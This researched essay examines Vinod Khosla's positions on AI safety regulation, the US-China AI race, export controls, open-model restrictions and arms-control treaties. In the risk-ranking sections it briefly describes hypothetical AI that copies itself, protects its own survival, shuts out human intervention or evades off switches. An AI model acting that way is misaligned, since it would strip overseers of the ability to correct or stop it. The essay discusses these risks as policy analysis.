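# Vinod Khosla's views on AI regulation and government policy

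## Who Khosla is and how he ranks the risks of AI

Vinod Khosla is an Indian-born American technology investor. He opposes broad AI safety regulation, meaning binding rules on developing or releasing AI models in general, and he wants the US government to help keep American AI ahead of China's. He bases both positions on his judgement of which AI dangers are largest.

Khosla co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems in 1982 and formed the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures in 2004, according to Beltran (2023), in *Vinod Khosla sees risk ahead*. In 2019 the firm put $50 million into OpenAI, later the developer of ChatGPT, which was then a nonprofit with no clear way of making money. The deal valued OpenAI at $1 billion, so the firm bought about 5%. Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI's original VC bet*, reports that the investment was twice as large as any first investment Khosla had made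 in 40 years, and that he sent his investors a letter of apology admitting how "foolhardy" it looked. By mid-2026 OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Khosla's stake is worth less than 5% of that, because each later issue of shares shrinks an early holder's fraction. Lazarus says only that the stake is probably worth billions, and the website Parameter gives an unconfirmed figure of about $1.5 billion.

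### What the stake does to the argument

Khosla therefore stands to gain or lose a great deal from AI law. Rules that delay new models or make them more expensive to build would burden OpenAI, and limits on its Chinese competitors would help it, so both halves of his programme suit his portfolio. That is a reason to check his argument more carefully than a disinterested person's, since people with money at stake tend to notice evidence that favours them. But his investments don't make his argument wrong, because whether Chinese AI endangers democracies depends on facts about China and AI.

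Self-interest also explains less of Khosla's position than one might expect. He was already calling the danger from AI manageable in 2015, four years before he invested in OpenAI. He told Lazarus that he backed the company partly because he did not want Chinese AI to dominate the West, though he was recalling this in 2026. In Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026), he says the government should tax capital gains as ordinary income and explains that this would cost investors like him a lot of money. OpenAI itself has also moved towards supporting regulation. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

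### Four terms

A frontier model, which Khosla usually calls a "state-of-the-art model", is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Open release, which he calls open sourcing, means publishing a model so that anyone can download and run it. The developer cannot recall copies once they are out, which matters for Khosla's wish to restrict open release. Several Chinese developers release models openly, and American companies use them. For example, Airbnb's customer-service chatbot runs on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

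Export controls are government limits on selling chips, equipment or technology to other countries. In late 2022, the Biden administration broadly restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Trump administration has since tightened some restrictions and loosened others (Gordon, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*). Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. A federal AI law with a preemption clause could cancel California's AI rules even if it put little in their place.

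### The ranking from 2015 to 2026

In December 2015 a user of the question-and-answer site Quora asked Khosla about Elon Musk's remark that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat". Khosla replied that the concern was valid but "probably more manageable than he might intimate". He wrote that he could think of scarier technologies and named CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, but in the same sentence he called its potential "equally scary". The title of Higginbotham (2015), *Top VC Says Gene Editing Is Riskier Than Artificial Intelligence*, is therefore stronger than his own words. He mentioned China only as a place where researchers were already editing human genes. He thought it might take 20, 30 or 50 years for computers to take over, and that this was unlikely within five.

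Eight years later, Khosla put China at the top of his list. He spoke at a conference in San Francisco in December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman and then taken him back, and he was still angry with the board members responsible. He said the risk of "sentient AI killing us" existed but was about the same as the risk of an asteroid destroying everyone. Robison (2023), in *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk*, quotes him adding that it was "sort of not worthy of a conversation". Khosla considered the danger from China "orders of magnitude" higher.

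Some of what Khosla feared from China was immediate. He put the chance that Chinese bots would be influential in the 2024 US election at 95%, one of the very few probabilities he has given for any of these risks. "Influential" is hard to test, and by the following September his examples had changed. He described Russian interference as already under way but asked readers to imagine the Chinese bots.

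That later text, the long Khosla Ventures essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, published in September 2024, is quite different in tone. Khosla now called a "sentient, independent, malevolent AI" probably the most significant threat AI poses and one "we must take seriously". He accepted that a "hard take-off", in which AI rapidly escapes human control, was a real possibility. He wanted much more public money for safety research, and he wanted built-in off switches to become compulsory after testing. But he still ranked the dangers in the same order, describing sentient AI elsewhere in the essay as a "small" risk and falling behind China as by far the largest.

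His argument about China is economic. He expects the country that leads in AI to be able to offer the rest of the world services such as free AI doctors and tutors. The resulting economic power would give it political influence in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, and eventually spread its political system. He adds that a China weakened by debt and an ageing population would be more desperate, and so more dangerous.

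In May 2025 Khosla turned the essay into slides, titled *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, and shortened its concessions. Khosla (2025) writes that "the real nightmare is losing to bad regimes, not rogue code" and dismisses "doomtalk" as a luxury of Ivy League academics, though he still proposes to "overfund" safety. On one slide he asks whether Mark Zuckerberg or Xi Jinping is scarier. This condenses the essay's argument that the heads of technology companies answer to customers, boards and shareholders, while Xi does not. Khosla therefore ranks corporate power, like rogue code, as a lesser risk than China.

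Khosla restated the ranking in 2026. In March he described the United States as being in a "techno-economic war" with China, his name for the contest over technology, economic power and political influence. In June, in Making Sense's *When Robots Take Over* (2026), the writer and podcaster Sam Harris asked him about AI that escapes human control. Khosla answered that no such risk "can be completely discounted", but that he worried much more about strong AI in the hands of Vladimir Putin or Xi. He suggested that this might be the largest danger in "expected value", meaning probability multiplied by impact. He had also begun to worry that American voters frightened for their jobs would elect politicians who stop AI from being used. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July Khosla was still sending people to the 2024 essay.

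Khosla's ranking of the risks has held since 2023, though his tone has gone back and forth. His expectations of AI have changed much more. In 2015 he thought a machine takeover might be half a century off, but he later told Harris that within ten years AI would be able to do almost anything of economic value. He has not said that this forecast has raised his estimate of the danger from AI itself, though one would expect it to.

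### Testing the ranking

The asteroid comparison is the closest Khosla has come to putting a number on the risk of AI catastrophe, and taken literally it is a very strong claim. Scientists can measure how often impacts happen by counting asteroids and craters. The last impact to cause a mass extinction was about 66 million years ago, and one such event in that time works out to roughly a one in 660,000 chance per century.

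There is no such record for AI catastrophe. Nobody has yet built a machine that outmatches humanity, so there are no cases from which to calculate a rate, and every estimate is a judgement based on arguments. Domination of the world through AI has no base rate either. The phrase "orders of magnitude" is no substitute for one, since a danger a thousand times likelier than one in 660,000 still has only a one in 660 chance of happening.

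The harms also differ in size. Khosla speaks of AI "killing us" but of China destroying "our system". People might one day throw off Chinese domination, but nobody would be left to recover from extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that China has a 20% chance of winning the AI race and dominating the world, and count that harm as 1. The expected harm is then 0.2. An AI catastrophe that is *k* times as bad and has probability *p* has an expected harm of *p* × *k*, so it is the larger danger if *p* exceeds 0.2 ÷ *k*.

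| How many times worse than Chinese domination an AI catastrophe would be | Probability of catastrophe at which the two dangers are equal |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% |

If a catastrophe is only as likely as an asteroid strike, China comes first in every row, and the catastrophe would have to be about 130,000 times as bad to change that. At odds of 1%, China comes first only in the top row. Khosla's ranking therefore holds up fairly well if he means the asteroid comparison, but it is open to dispute if he means only that the risk is low.

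Since 2023 he has moved from the first towards the second. The essay and the slides list asteroids with pandemics and nuclear war, which are far more likely, and by June 2026 he said only that he could not rule out a takeover. That is more reasonable than "not worthy of a conversation", but it gives up the figure that made his ranking secure without replacing it. Harris pointed out that anyone who ranks the dangers this way must think an AI catastrophe quite unlikely, and Khosla seems to have agreed.

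Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, take the danger much more seriously. According to Khosla's summary in the essay, they warn that AI could copy itself, protect its own survival, shut out human intervention and exploit weak points in digital infrastructure. Bengio also fears what malicious people would do with such systems, and he wants countries to regulate AI together. None of these dangers requires an AI to have feelings or to hate anyone. Khosla describes an AI that is sentient, independent and malevolent all at once, which is less likely than what Hinton and Bengio are worried about.

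His main reply is that there will be many AIs, and they are unlikely to all turn against humanity at once. This partly answers the worry that a single machine will seize control. The argument is weaker if the systems share training methods, and therefore faults, or if one of them can do enormous damage before the others stop it.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with his fear of China. Khosla expects many AIs serving different interests to prevent anyone from consolidating power, yet he also expects the winner of the AI race to shape the world's political order. If rival AIs hold each other in check, Western ones should be able to check Chinese ones. He could answer that AIs can check each other only when they are nearly equal, so the West must not fall behind. But then they couldn't check a rogue AI that had pulled ahead of the rest either.

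Khosla also argues that safety research is advancing. He cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes building AI that is uncertain about its objectives and so keeps asking for human approval. Russell's design would protect people only if developers adopt it and it works.

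In *Why Vinod Khosla Is All In on AI* (Rajvanshi, 2024), Khosla said "we're nowhere near where we need to be" on explainability, the degree to which people can tell why a model produced a given output. But he expected steady progress over the next decade. His confidence therefore depends on research keeping pace with AI capability, which he expects to rise very fast.

Khosla also argues, less convincingly, that AI is either powerful enough to understand and follow directions or it is not, and that critics cannot claim both. An AI could understand an instruction and still not follow it.

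Khosla also weighs the danger of China winning the AI race and the danger of losing control of AI as if they were separate, but the race may itself make a loss of control more likely. Harris suggested to him that someone who saw a reasonable chance of "racing toward a cliff" would probably not worry about China winning. Analysts used the same image in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, has written that neither country wins if humans lose control of the technology, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). If they are right, moving faster lowers the risk of China winning but raises the risk of losing control, so even an accurate ranking of the two cannot tell a government how fast to go. For that, Khosla needs the separate claim that regulation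 would make the United States lose its lead.

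## His case against broad safety regulation

Khosla makes that claim most directly in *What is at stake in this AI based techno-economic war*, a short essay on the rivalry with China, where he writes that regulation "could tilt the race in our adversary's direction". The essay is undated, but it mentions "the unveiling of the power of AI in the last two years", which points to 2023 or 2024. It shares several sentences with the much longer essay on dystopia and utopia that his firm published on 20 September 2024. It is probably the older of the two, because in it Khosla still considers an asteroid strike more likely than destruction by sentient AI.

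Together with his interviews, the two essays give an argument in five steps:

1. The country that leads in AI gains economic power and spreads its values. "Whoever wins the AI race will win the economic race."
2. "Aggressive AI regulation or calls for slowdown" would risk costing the United States some of its momentum.
3. Governments are too slow to regulate AI well and cannot recruit the engineers they would need. "They can't hire these people."
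4. Treaties cannot hold China to the same limits, because nobody can verify how a country uses AI. They are "a fool's errand".
5. The government should therefore spend much more on safety research "but not aggressively regulate AI".

### A race with one winner

Khosla has described the technology contest between the US and China in much the same way since at least 2023, when Stars and Stripes (2023) reported his prediction of a "techno-economic war" lasting two decades. In *Vinod Khosla Shares Insights Into Future of Sino-American Tech Competition*, from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), he calls it a "war for political philosophy" and doubts the common assumption that the West will win.

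Some of his other remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea of an AI race that one country wins. He told Rajvanshi that Japan and India would want their own models, partly for national defence. He told Fortune that the lead among AI companies would probably change every six months. If so, a country could hardly keep the lead permanently unless all the leading companies were its own.

Chinese policy doesn't look much like a race either. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most tasks. The March 2026 five-year plan mentions AGI only cautiously, and the state has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require. Chinese planners compare AI to steam engines and electricity, which were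 not races that any country won. Transformer's main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, so the publication may have its own leaning. It does acknowledge that in 2017 China set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.

These facts weaken Khosla's argument less than they weaken the view that the first country with AGI will immediately dominate. He is concerned with which country will supply the world with cheap AI doctors and tutors, and a Chinese strategy of efficiency and wide adoption suits that competition well. According to Gordon, Chinese open models are already becoming more popular with developers and businesses around the world. The rivalry is therefore real, but it resembles a competition for market share, in which the loser keeps some customers and can later win back others.

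Holding back one frontier model for a month matters little in a contest over adoption, but banning AI from whole professions could matter a great deal, so Khosla should worry more about limits on use. His most specific complaints are in fact about such limits. Munis (2026), in *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish*, reports that he objects to a New York bill that would stop AI from giving medical or legal advice. He also told Fortune that German law keeps robots from working in shops on Sundays, and called this "the stupidest policy you could do". Neither measure deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models.

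### What a rule costs

In March 2023 a group of technology executives and academics called for a six-month pause in developing advanced AI, and more than 27,000 people eventually signed. Khosla objected that China could "take many more risks, make many more errors", according to *A top venture capitalist says China's ability to take risks* (Prakash, 2023). He also said he "80%" suspected that Elon Musk, one of the first signatories, wanted time to catch up. That may have been true, since Musk was then starting a rival to OpenAI, but his motive has no bearing on what harm a pause would have done. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also thought a pause would simply benefit China, but he still wanted rules and called for everyone to meet at once to discuss "appropriate guardrails".

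The delay caused by a pause is the easiest to estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States leads China by six months and that both would otherwise advance at the same speed. A six-month American pause would erase that lead if China kept working. Khosla gives no estimate for any other rule, and the delay would vary greatly from one rule to another.

| Rule | What happens to a six-month lead |
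|---|---|
| A six-month pause in the United States alone | It disappears at once |
| Safety tests that delay each release by a month while work on the next model continues | It falls to five months and stays there |
| Requirements that slow all American development by 10% | It shrinks by 1.2 months a year and disappears after five years |

Khosla's fear is most justified for rules that slow research, because the delay they cause grows for as long as they are in force. A fixed one-month wait before each release still delays it by only a month, however long the rule lasts.

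Khosla doesn't quantify the American lead over China. Gordon reports that the best Chinese models perform nearly as well as the leading American ones. This helps Khosla's case, because the United States can give up little of a small lead for the sake of safety. But Chinese developers narrowed the gap while the United States had no broad federal safety law, so a lack of rules doesn't secure the lead.

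In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build tools that could slow automated AI development, which is different from asking for a slowdown now. SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatories in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The number had passed 1,200 by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Amodei also wants export controls to keep democracies ahead of China, so he evidently sees no contradiction between fearing China and wanting the means to slow AI development.

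Khosla cites Europe as an example of what heavy regulation does, telling Rajvanshi that Europeans had "regulated themselves out of any technology developments", AI included. He offered no evidence that rules were the cause, and the timing weakens his claim about AI. The European Union's AI Act came into force only in August 2024, the month of the interview, when American companies were already well ahead. Older laws on privacy and employment may have held European companies back, but so may a shortage of venture capital and a market divided by language. In the same interview, Khosla named a European developer, Mistral, as an example of the regional models he expects to see.

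### Slow government and scarce experts

Khosla questioned government's competence to regulate AI shortly after the 2024 essay came out. In *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI's climate impact*, Albergotti (2024) asked him about public money for data centres, but Khosla moved on to regulation. He said engineers three years out of a PhD were earning $1 million or more, which no government could pay. He also said AI companies revise their plans every six months, but "you can't change policy every six months or 12 months".

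The shortage of experts is real, but it is at least as good a reason to pay regulators more as to have no regulator. Legislators can also write rules that need fewer experts and less revision. A law that requires developers to test for certain dangers, publish the results and report accidents can stay the same while the tests change, and the developers' own engineers do most of the work. Regulators of aircraft and medicines already rely heavily on evidence from manufacturers. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) reports that a pioneer of modern AI has proposed treating the technology like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.

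Khosla would point to nuclear energy as a comparison. He supports it enthusiastically and has invested in it, but he told Albergotti that lawsuits and local opposition stretch the permitting of a single plant to 10 or 15 years. A licensing system like that would be ruinous for AI. Nuclear energy is also the worst case among the examples, since new drugs reach the market every year under strict regulators.

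The industry could also get around the pay problem by staffing its own regulator. American stockbrokers do this through FINRA, a private body that enforces rules under government supervision and gets most of its money from members' fees. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, attacked the idea of a "FINRA for AI" in August 2026, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). He feared that voluntary standards would become compulsory and put open models at a disadvantage. Khosla has less reason to share that fear because he already wants limits on the open release of frontier models, but he has no known position on the proposal.

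The argument that government is too incompetent to regulate AI also undermines Khosla's own programme. He wants the government to decide which safety research to fund, whether an off switch works, and which technology to keep from China, but it cannot judge any of these if it cannot hire people who understand AI. His remark at Stanford that "experts are almost never right" about change counts against detailed rules based on forecasts, but equally against a confident forecast that the danger from AI is small.

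### Treaties and verification

Khosla argues that a deal with China to limit AI could not work because a country can hide its use of AI, whereas everyone notices when it uses a nuclear or biological weapon. He needs this claim because the United States would not lose its lead by regulating AI if China accepted the same limits.

However, arms control rarely relies on detecting a weapon's use. Under nuclear treaties, inspectors have counted missiles and visited uranium plants long before any explosion. Biological weapons are a poor example for Khosla, who treats them as verifiable, because the 1972 convention against them has no inspection system and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. That history does support his distrust of treaties without verification.

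A large data centre is the closest AI equivalent to a uranium plant. In 2024, Albergotti asked Khosla about sites that would draw five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Khosla replied that data centres take five years to build and power plants can take longer. Satellites can detect construction on that scale, and very few companies make the most advanced chips, so a treaty could start with registering chips and inspecting the largest sites.

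Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors would probably need tamper-proof records of the computing, and both sides would fear exposing their secrets. Chinese developers have learned to get strong results from limited hardware, and anyone who holds a finished model can copy it to a smaller site. Khosla is therefore largely right about a treaty on how countries use AI, but he is too quick to dismiss one on training the largest models. He asks in his essay whether readers are "ready to trust Xi". A treaty with inspections would not require that trust, since countries insist on inspections when they distrust each other.

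Talk of winning the AI race may make a deal less likely. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration published an AI plan whose opening line described a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at the conference said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

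By spring 2026 the United States and China were considering official talks on AI, and in November Britain called for an international agreement that humans must keep control of it. Khosla has no known response to either, though he would presumably ask how anyone could check that a country was following that principle. Even if he is right that no treaty can work, that only justifies limiting the burden of American rules, because an American model that escaped control would endanger Americans whatever China did.

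### Research, off switches and explainability

Khosla wants research instead of aggressive regulation. He told Rajvanshi that national funding for universities should go mainly to safety research. In the 2024 Khosla Ventures essay, he also asks the federal government to spend more on safety research and on detecting AI, though he doesn't say how much.

Khosla trusts AI companies to apply safety research without being forced to. He told Rajvanshi he didn't believe any major developer was ignoring safety. He also said they would not share everything after spending billions of dollars, so one company may repeat a mistake another has already learned to avoid.

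Khosla does want some binding rules. He would make off switches compulsory for AI models in general once the switches have been tested, though a switch would stop only the copies that a developer controls, and only if the model could not get around it. He also accepts legal limits on some uses of AI, such as surveillance, and he thought President Biden's executive order on AI was reasonably balanced. He told Rajvanshi that regulation "has a role to play" and that the difficult questions are "how much, and when". His disagreement with supporters of safety rules is therefore partly one of degree, but it is hard to say how large a part because he never defines "aggressive".

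Khosla opposes making full explainability a condition of deployment. He expects explainability to improve gradually over a decade, so a rule requiring all of it in advance could keep frontier models off the market for years. He is right that this would be extreme. Regulators approve medicines without knowing exactly how they work, but they do require trials. A government could likewise require evidence of how a model behaves without requiring an explanation of every output, and Khosla's objection doesn't apply to such a rule.

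Secrecy can also be an obstacle to explainability. Khosla told Albergotti that users of OpenAI's new reasoning model could not ask it how it had reached a conclusion, because the answer might give hints about the technology. More university research would not remove that restriction. Khosla has invested in Symbolica, a British start-up working on a different kind of model. He says explainability will come "for free" with these models if they work.

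Khosla also has a moral reason for opposing delay. In the 2024 essay he compares "the remote possibility of sentient AI killing 6 million people" with the certainty that six million children die every year for lack of basic medical care. His figure comes from research about 20 years old, and fewer than five million children under five now die each year from all causes. The current toll is still a powerful reason to develop AI doctors quickly. But many of these children die for lack of vaccines, clean water and nurses, which software cannot supply, and a medical service that runs on existing models need not wait for tests of the next frontier model. Khosla also tilts the comparison in his favor by capping the AI disaster at six million deaths, when the people he is arguing with fear human extinction.

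### "No regulation before its time"

Khosla closes the 2024 essay by adapting an old slogan about wine: "there is need for regulation but no regulation before its time". He gives no test for when that time has come, either in the two essays or in his interviews with Rajvanshi, Albergotti and Fortune. He could have named a capability, such as an AI's ability to copy itself onto other computers, or a number of serious accidents, or a lead over China big enough to allow some delay. Without such a test, he can always say that it is too early to regulate, and nobody can show that he is wrong.

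The race with China gives Khosla a continuing reason to oppose broad safety regulation. In 2023 he expected the race to last two decades, but in March 2026 he told Fortune that AI would be capable of doing 80% of all jobs by about 2030. On that timetable, AI could transform the economy well before the race ends.

On the economy, Khosla has become less willing to wait. In the 2024 essay he warned against "premature action at a national scale" and recommended small policy changes over the following decade. In July 2026 he signed a statement calling for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI. *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (Deutscher, 2026) presents the statement as a call for regulation. But according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the statement is about preparing for AI's economic effects, so his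 signature doesn't commit him to safety rules for models.

One of the organisers, the economist Anton Korinek, said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". That reasoning applies even more strongly to safety, because a country cannot undo a catastrophe the way it can repeal a bad tax. Khosla could reply that mass job losses are much more likely than a rogue AI. The argument would then depend on how he ranks the risks.

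Khosla is not known to have said anything in 2026 that suggests he has changed his mind about safety regulation. After Senator Bernie Sanders and Ro Khanna spoke about the dangers of AI at Stanford in February, Khosla called them "morons" who would "stop all the good AI can do", according to Parwaz Radio's *'Bad outcomes'*. In March he praised the Trump administration for "less regulation" and said that politics was the biggest danger to the adoption of AI. He is not known to have said that the year's advances or accidents have brought the time for regulation closer.

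## The security measures he supports against China

Khosla has wanted restrictions aimed at China for years, though he thinks it is too early for aggressive safety rules. In his essay on the techno-economic war, he calls technological leadership "an existential priority worthy of wartime mobilization". He asks for strong export controls, a ban on foreign companies' AI research offices in the United States, and a law admitting more skilled technical workers. In interviews, he has also supported banning the open release of state-of-the-art models and relying less on Taiwan for chips.

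### Export controls

The essay doesn't say which exports the government should control, but in a Bloomberg interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on AI export controls*, Khosla says the United States should control state-of-the-art AI "as closely as we control nuclear technology". He adds that his concern goes beyond national security to economic and political power, which makes his case broader than the usual military one. If the danger is that China will supply the world with AI doctors, chips used to train medical models matter as much as those used in missiles.

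Chip controls limit how much computing a rival can do. Developers train frontier models on very large numbers of advanced chips and need many more to serve customers, so a country with fewer or slower chips is at a disadvantage in both training and serving. The nuclear comparison suits chips better than finished models, because chips are physical goods from a few makers, while models are easy to copy.

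The controls have left China far behind in chips but not in models. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said that the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, was six times better than anything available to China, and that China did not plan to match it within two years. But Chinese models have trailed the best American models by an average of only seven months since 2023, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to the House select committee on China.

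One reason is that restricted chips still reach China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there, enough to fill a very large data centre. *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026) reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the hardware company Supermicro over an alleged scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion worth. But the seven-month gap doesn't prove that the controls failed, because Chinese developers might have caught up if they had had unlimited chips.

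The controls have also had a drawback. According to Gordon, they pushed Chinese companies to invest in local chipmaking, and Huawei now makes processors that partly replace Nvidia's. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) describes the same trade-off in the latest tightening, which leaves Chinese developers with fewer chips now but gives Beijing more reason to make its own.

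Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on which of Khosla's two timetables for the race is right. If AI can do most jobs by about 2030, slowing China for a few years is very valuable, and China's chip industry may mature too late to matter. If the contest lasts two decades, the United States may have helped create the competitor it will face for most of that time.

### The limit on open release

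Khosla supports banning the open release of state-of-the-art models, but not of older ones. He told Joaquin (2024), in *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen*, that he had been lobbying for such a ban, which he called unusual for him given his "deep support for open source". According to APARC, he had argued at Stanford that openness lets other countries benefit from a technology without changing their values or contributing anything.

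Khosla has not said when a model stops being state of the art. He expects the lead among AI companies to change about every six months, so in practice the ban would only delay a model's publication until newer ones had overtaken it. The ban is meant to keep the best models from Chinese developers, which suggests a delay of about seven months, the average time they take to catch up. After that, they would already have a model as good, and a longer ban would mainly deprive Americans of access.

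In May 2024 Khosla appeared at the US Capitol with Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, as part of the Hill & Valley Forum, where lawmakers and technology executives meet to discuss competition with China. A Forbes feature excerpted by OODA Loop reports that he repeated his argument about economic power and called for locking down the leading American models. Upstream's *AI in the Techno-Economic War with China* (2024) reports that the session also covered whether the United States needs a new Manhattan Project.

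Khosla had used that comparison two months earlier in a public quarrel with fellow venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, reports that the quarrel began when Khosla defended OpenAI against a lawsuit from Elon Musk. Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source", and Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?"

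Andreessen's best argument accepted, for argument's sake, the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project. He said the project had security vetting, constant surveillance and armed guards, whereas AI companies had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". He assumed that China was already downloading their research every night. If he was right, keeping models closed would withhold them from American start-ups and universities but not from China. The Manhattan Project's own history gives his point some support, because Soviet spies infiltrated it and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

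Andreessen then rejected the comparison altogether. He wrote that AI is mathematics, and that companies of every size and open-source communities should be free to pursue it. He has long argued that openness prevents a few large companies and government agencies from controlling the best AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, pointed out that nobody was asking to ban closed AI, while some people were lobbying heavily to ban or limit open AI.

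Khosla conceded the point about security and wrote that national help with cyber defence should be "given and required" for all state-of-the-art AI. This is a reasonable answer to the risk of theft, but it means a ban on open release would achieve little without security rules as well. He replied to the argument about freedom only that the stakes were too high and that hostile states were the far greater danger.

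By the end of 2024 he had suggested a milder measure. He told Joaquin that OpenAI had delayed a new model by "a month or two" so that national security officials could examine it, and that this practice might let open-source AI coexist with national security. Officials could then clear some state-of-the-art models for release and hold back others. He still did not want China to have access to cutting-edge technology, and he said of research, "I'd prefer it if they published their research and we didn't."

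### The Gulf data centre

The Gulf states are a harder case than China because they are American partners with ties to China. In October 2024 Albergotti told Khosla that the United States was letting Nvidia sell its most advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, and that some national security experts distrusted the country because of those ties. Khosla answered that "we can't just not trust anybody". He said a data centre in the region was "probably fine", but sending technology still in development would probably not be appropriate. He wanted to keep state-of-the-art training "close to the chest".

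This line separates using a model from learning how to build one. A company in Abu Dhabi that runs a finished model gets the model's answers, but not the training code, the data or the record of failed experiments from which the developer learned what works.

Albergotti asked whether a country with a data centre big enough to train a frontier model could learn valuable secrets from it. Khosla replied that "it's hard to say what can be gotten from what". Some models can be reverse engineered and others can't, he said, "so we just have to be cautious".

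His doubt was justified, because using a model can reveal a good deal about it. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a more advanced one, which requires only customer access. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on China, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A data centre abroad adds the risk that someone will copy the model itself. A thief would not learn how the developer built it, but could run it indefinitely and train it further.

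Third parties can also use the chips, because Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them over the internet. The US Commerce Department moved to close this loophole in November 2026. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling such access. Whether a Gulf data centre is acceptable therefore depends on its customers and its security, but Khosla set no conditions on either.

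China has since proposed a similar restriction with more precise limits. *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* (Stan, 2026) describes draft rules from October 2026 that would restrict exports of the weights and source code of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on certain tests. (Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training.) Foreigners could still use the models through apps, but running one on a server abroad would count as an export. Khosla has not proposed a threshold like this. The draft also exempts open-source technology, which is what he most wants to restrict.

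### Research offices, skilled workers and Taiwan

Khosla writes in his essay that the United States "must not allow foreign companies to set up offices for AI research". He cites the Chinese company Baidu, which opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley. He told Fortune that Baidu was down the road from Google, "stealing all their best people by overpaying them", and that he saw this as the start of the AI battle and a reason to back OpenAI.

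As written, the ban would cover every foreign company. It would stop Symbolica, the British start-up in his own portfolio, from opening a research office in California. He probably means Chinese companies. The ban would make it harder for them to poach engineers, though they could still hire the same engineers to work in China.

Khosla, who came from India in 1976, also wants a "massive influx of highly educated tech talent", through a bipartisan bill separate from the more contentious issue of immigration reform. This could be the most effective of his measures, because an engineer who moves to the United States strengthens American AI and may weaken a rival's. But many of the world's best AI researchers are Chinese, and he doesn't say whether the bill would admit them. Admitting them would raise the risk of espionage that he warned about at Stanford, but excluding them would leave them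 to work for China.

Khosla told Albergotti that it was "absolutely critical" not to depend on Taiwan alone for chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, including Nvidia's, and a Chinese blockade or invasion could cut off American developers. Khosla cited the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States, though he warned that he was speculating about matters he did not fully understand. New factories are expensive and take years to build, but subsidising them does not restrict anyone or slow developers. His support for the subsidies seems inconsistent with his remark in the same interview that governments are too slow to take the risks of building AI infrastructure.

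### How far he agrees with Trump

In March 2026 Khosla told Fortune that he mostly disagreed with the Trump administration but mostly agreed "with their policy on AI". Shortly afterwards he said he agreed with "all of their policy on AI". Gordon notes that Khosla has criticised Trump on immigration, climate change and diplomacy, and in 2024 accused him of "depraved values". In the interview Khosla also called the Biden administration "pretty good" on winning the AI race.

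"All" cannot be literally true, because Khosla treats skilled immigration as part of the contest with China. It also fits badly with his call for strong export controls, because The News reports that Washington had approved exports of the H200 chip to China the previous December. The interviewer did not ask about chip sales, Khosla did not mention them, and he is not known to have said since whether he supports them.

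He could defend the sales by arguing that they may hold back Chinese chipmaking. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* explains that Chinese companies able to buy from Nvidia have less reason to buy from Huawei. But the chips also strengthen the Chinese AI industry that competes with America's, and could help China's army and intelligence services. By Khosla's own reasoning, these harms should outweigh that benefit, because if AI decides who has economic power, selling a rival chips six times better than its own is a very large concession.

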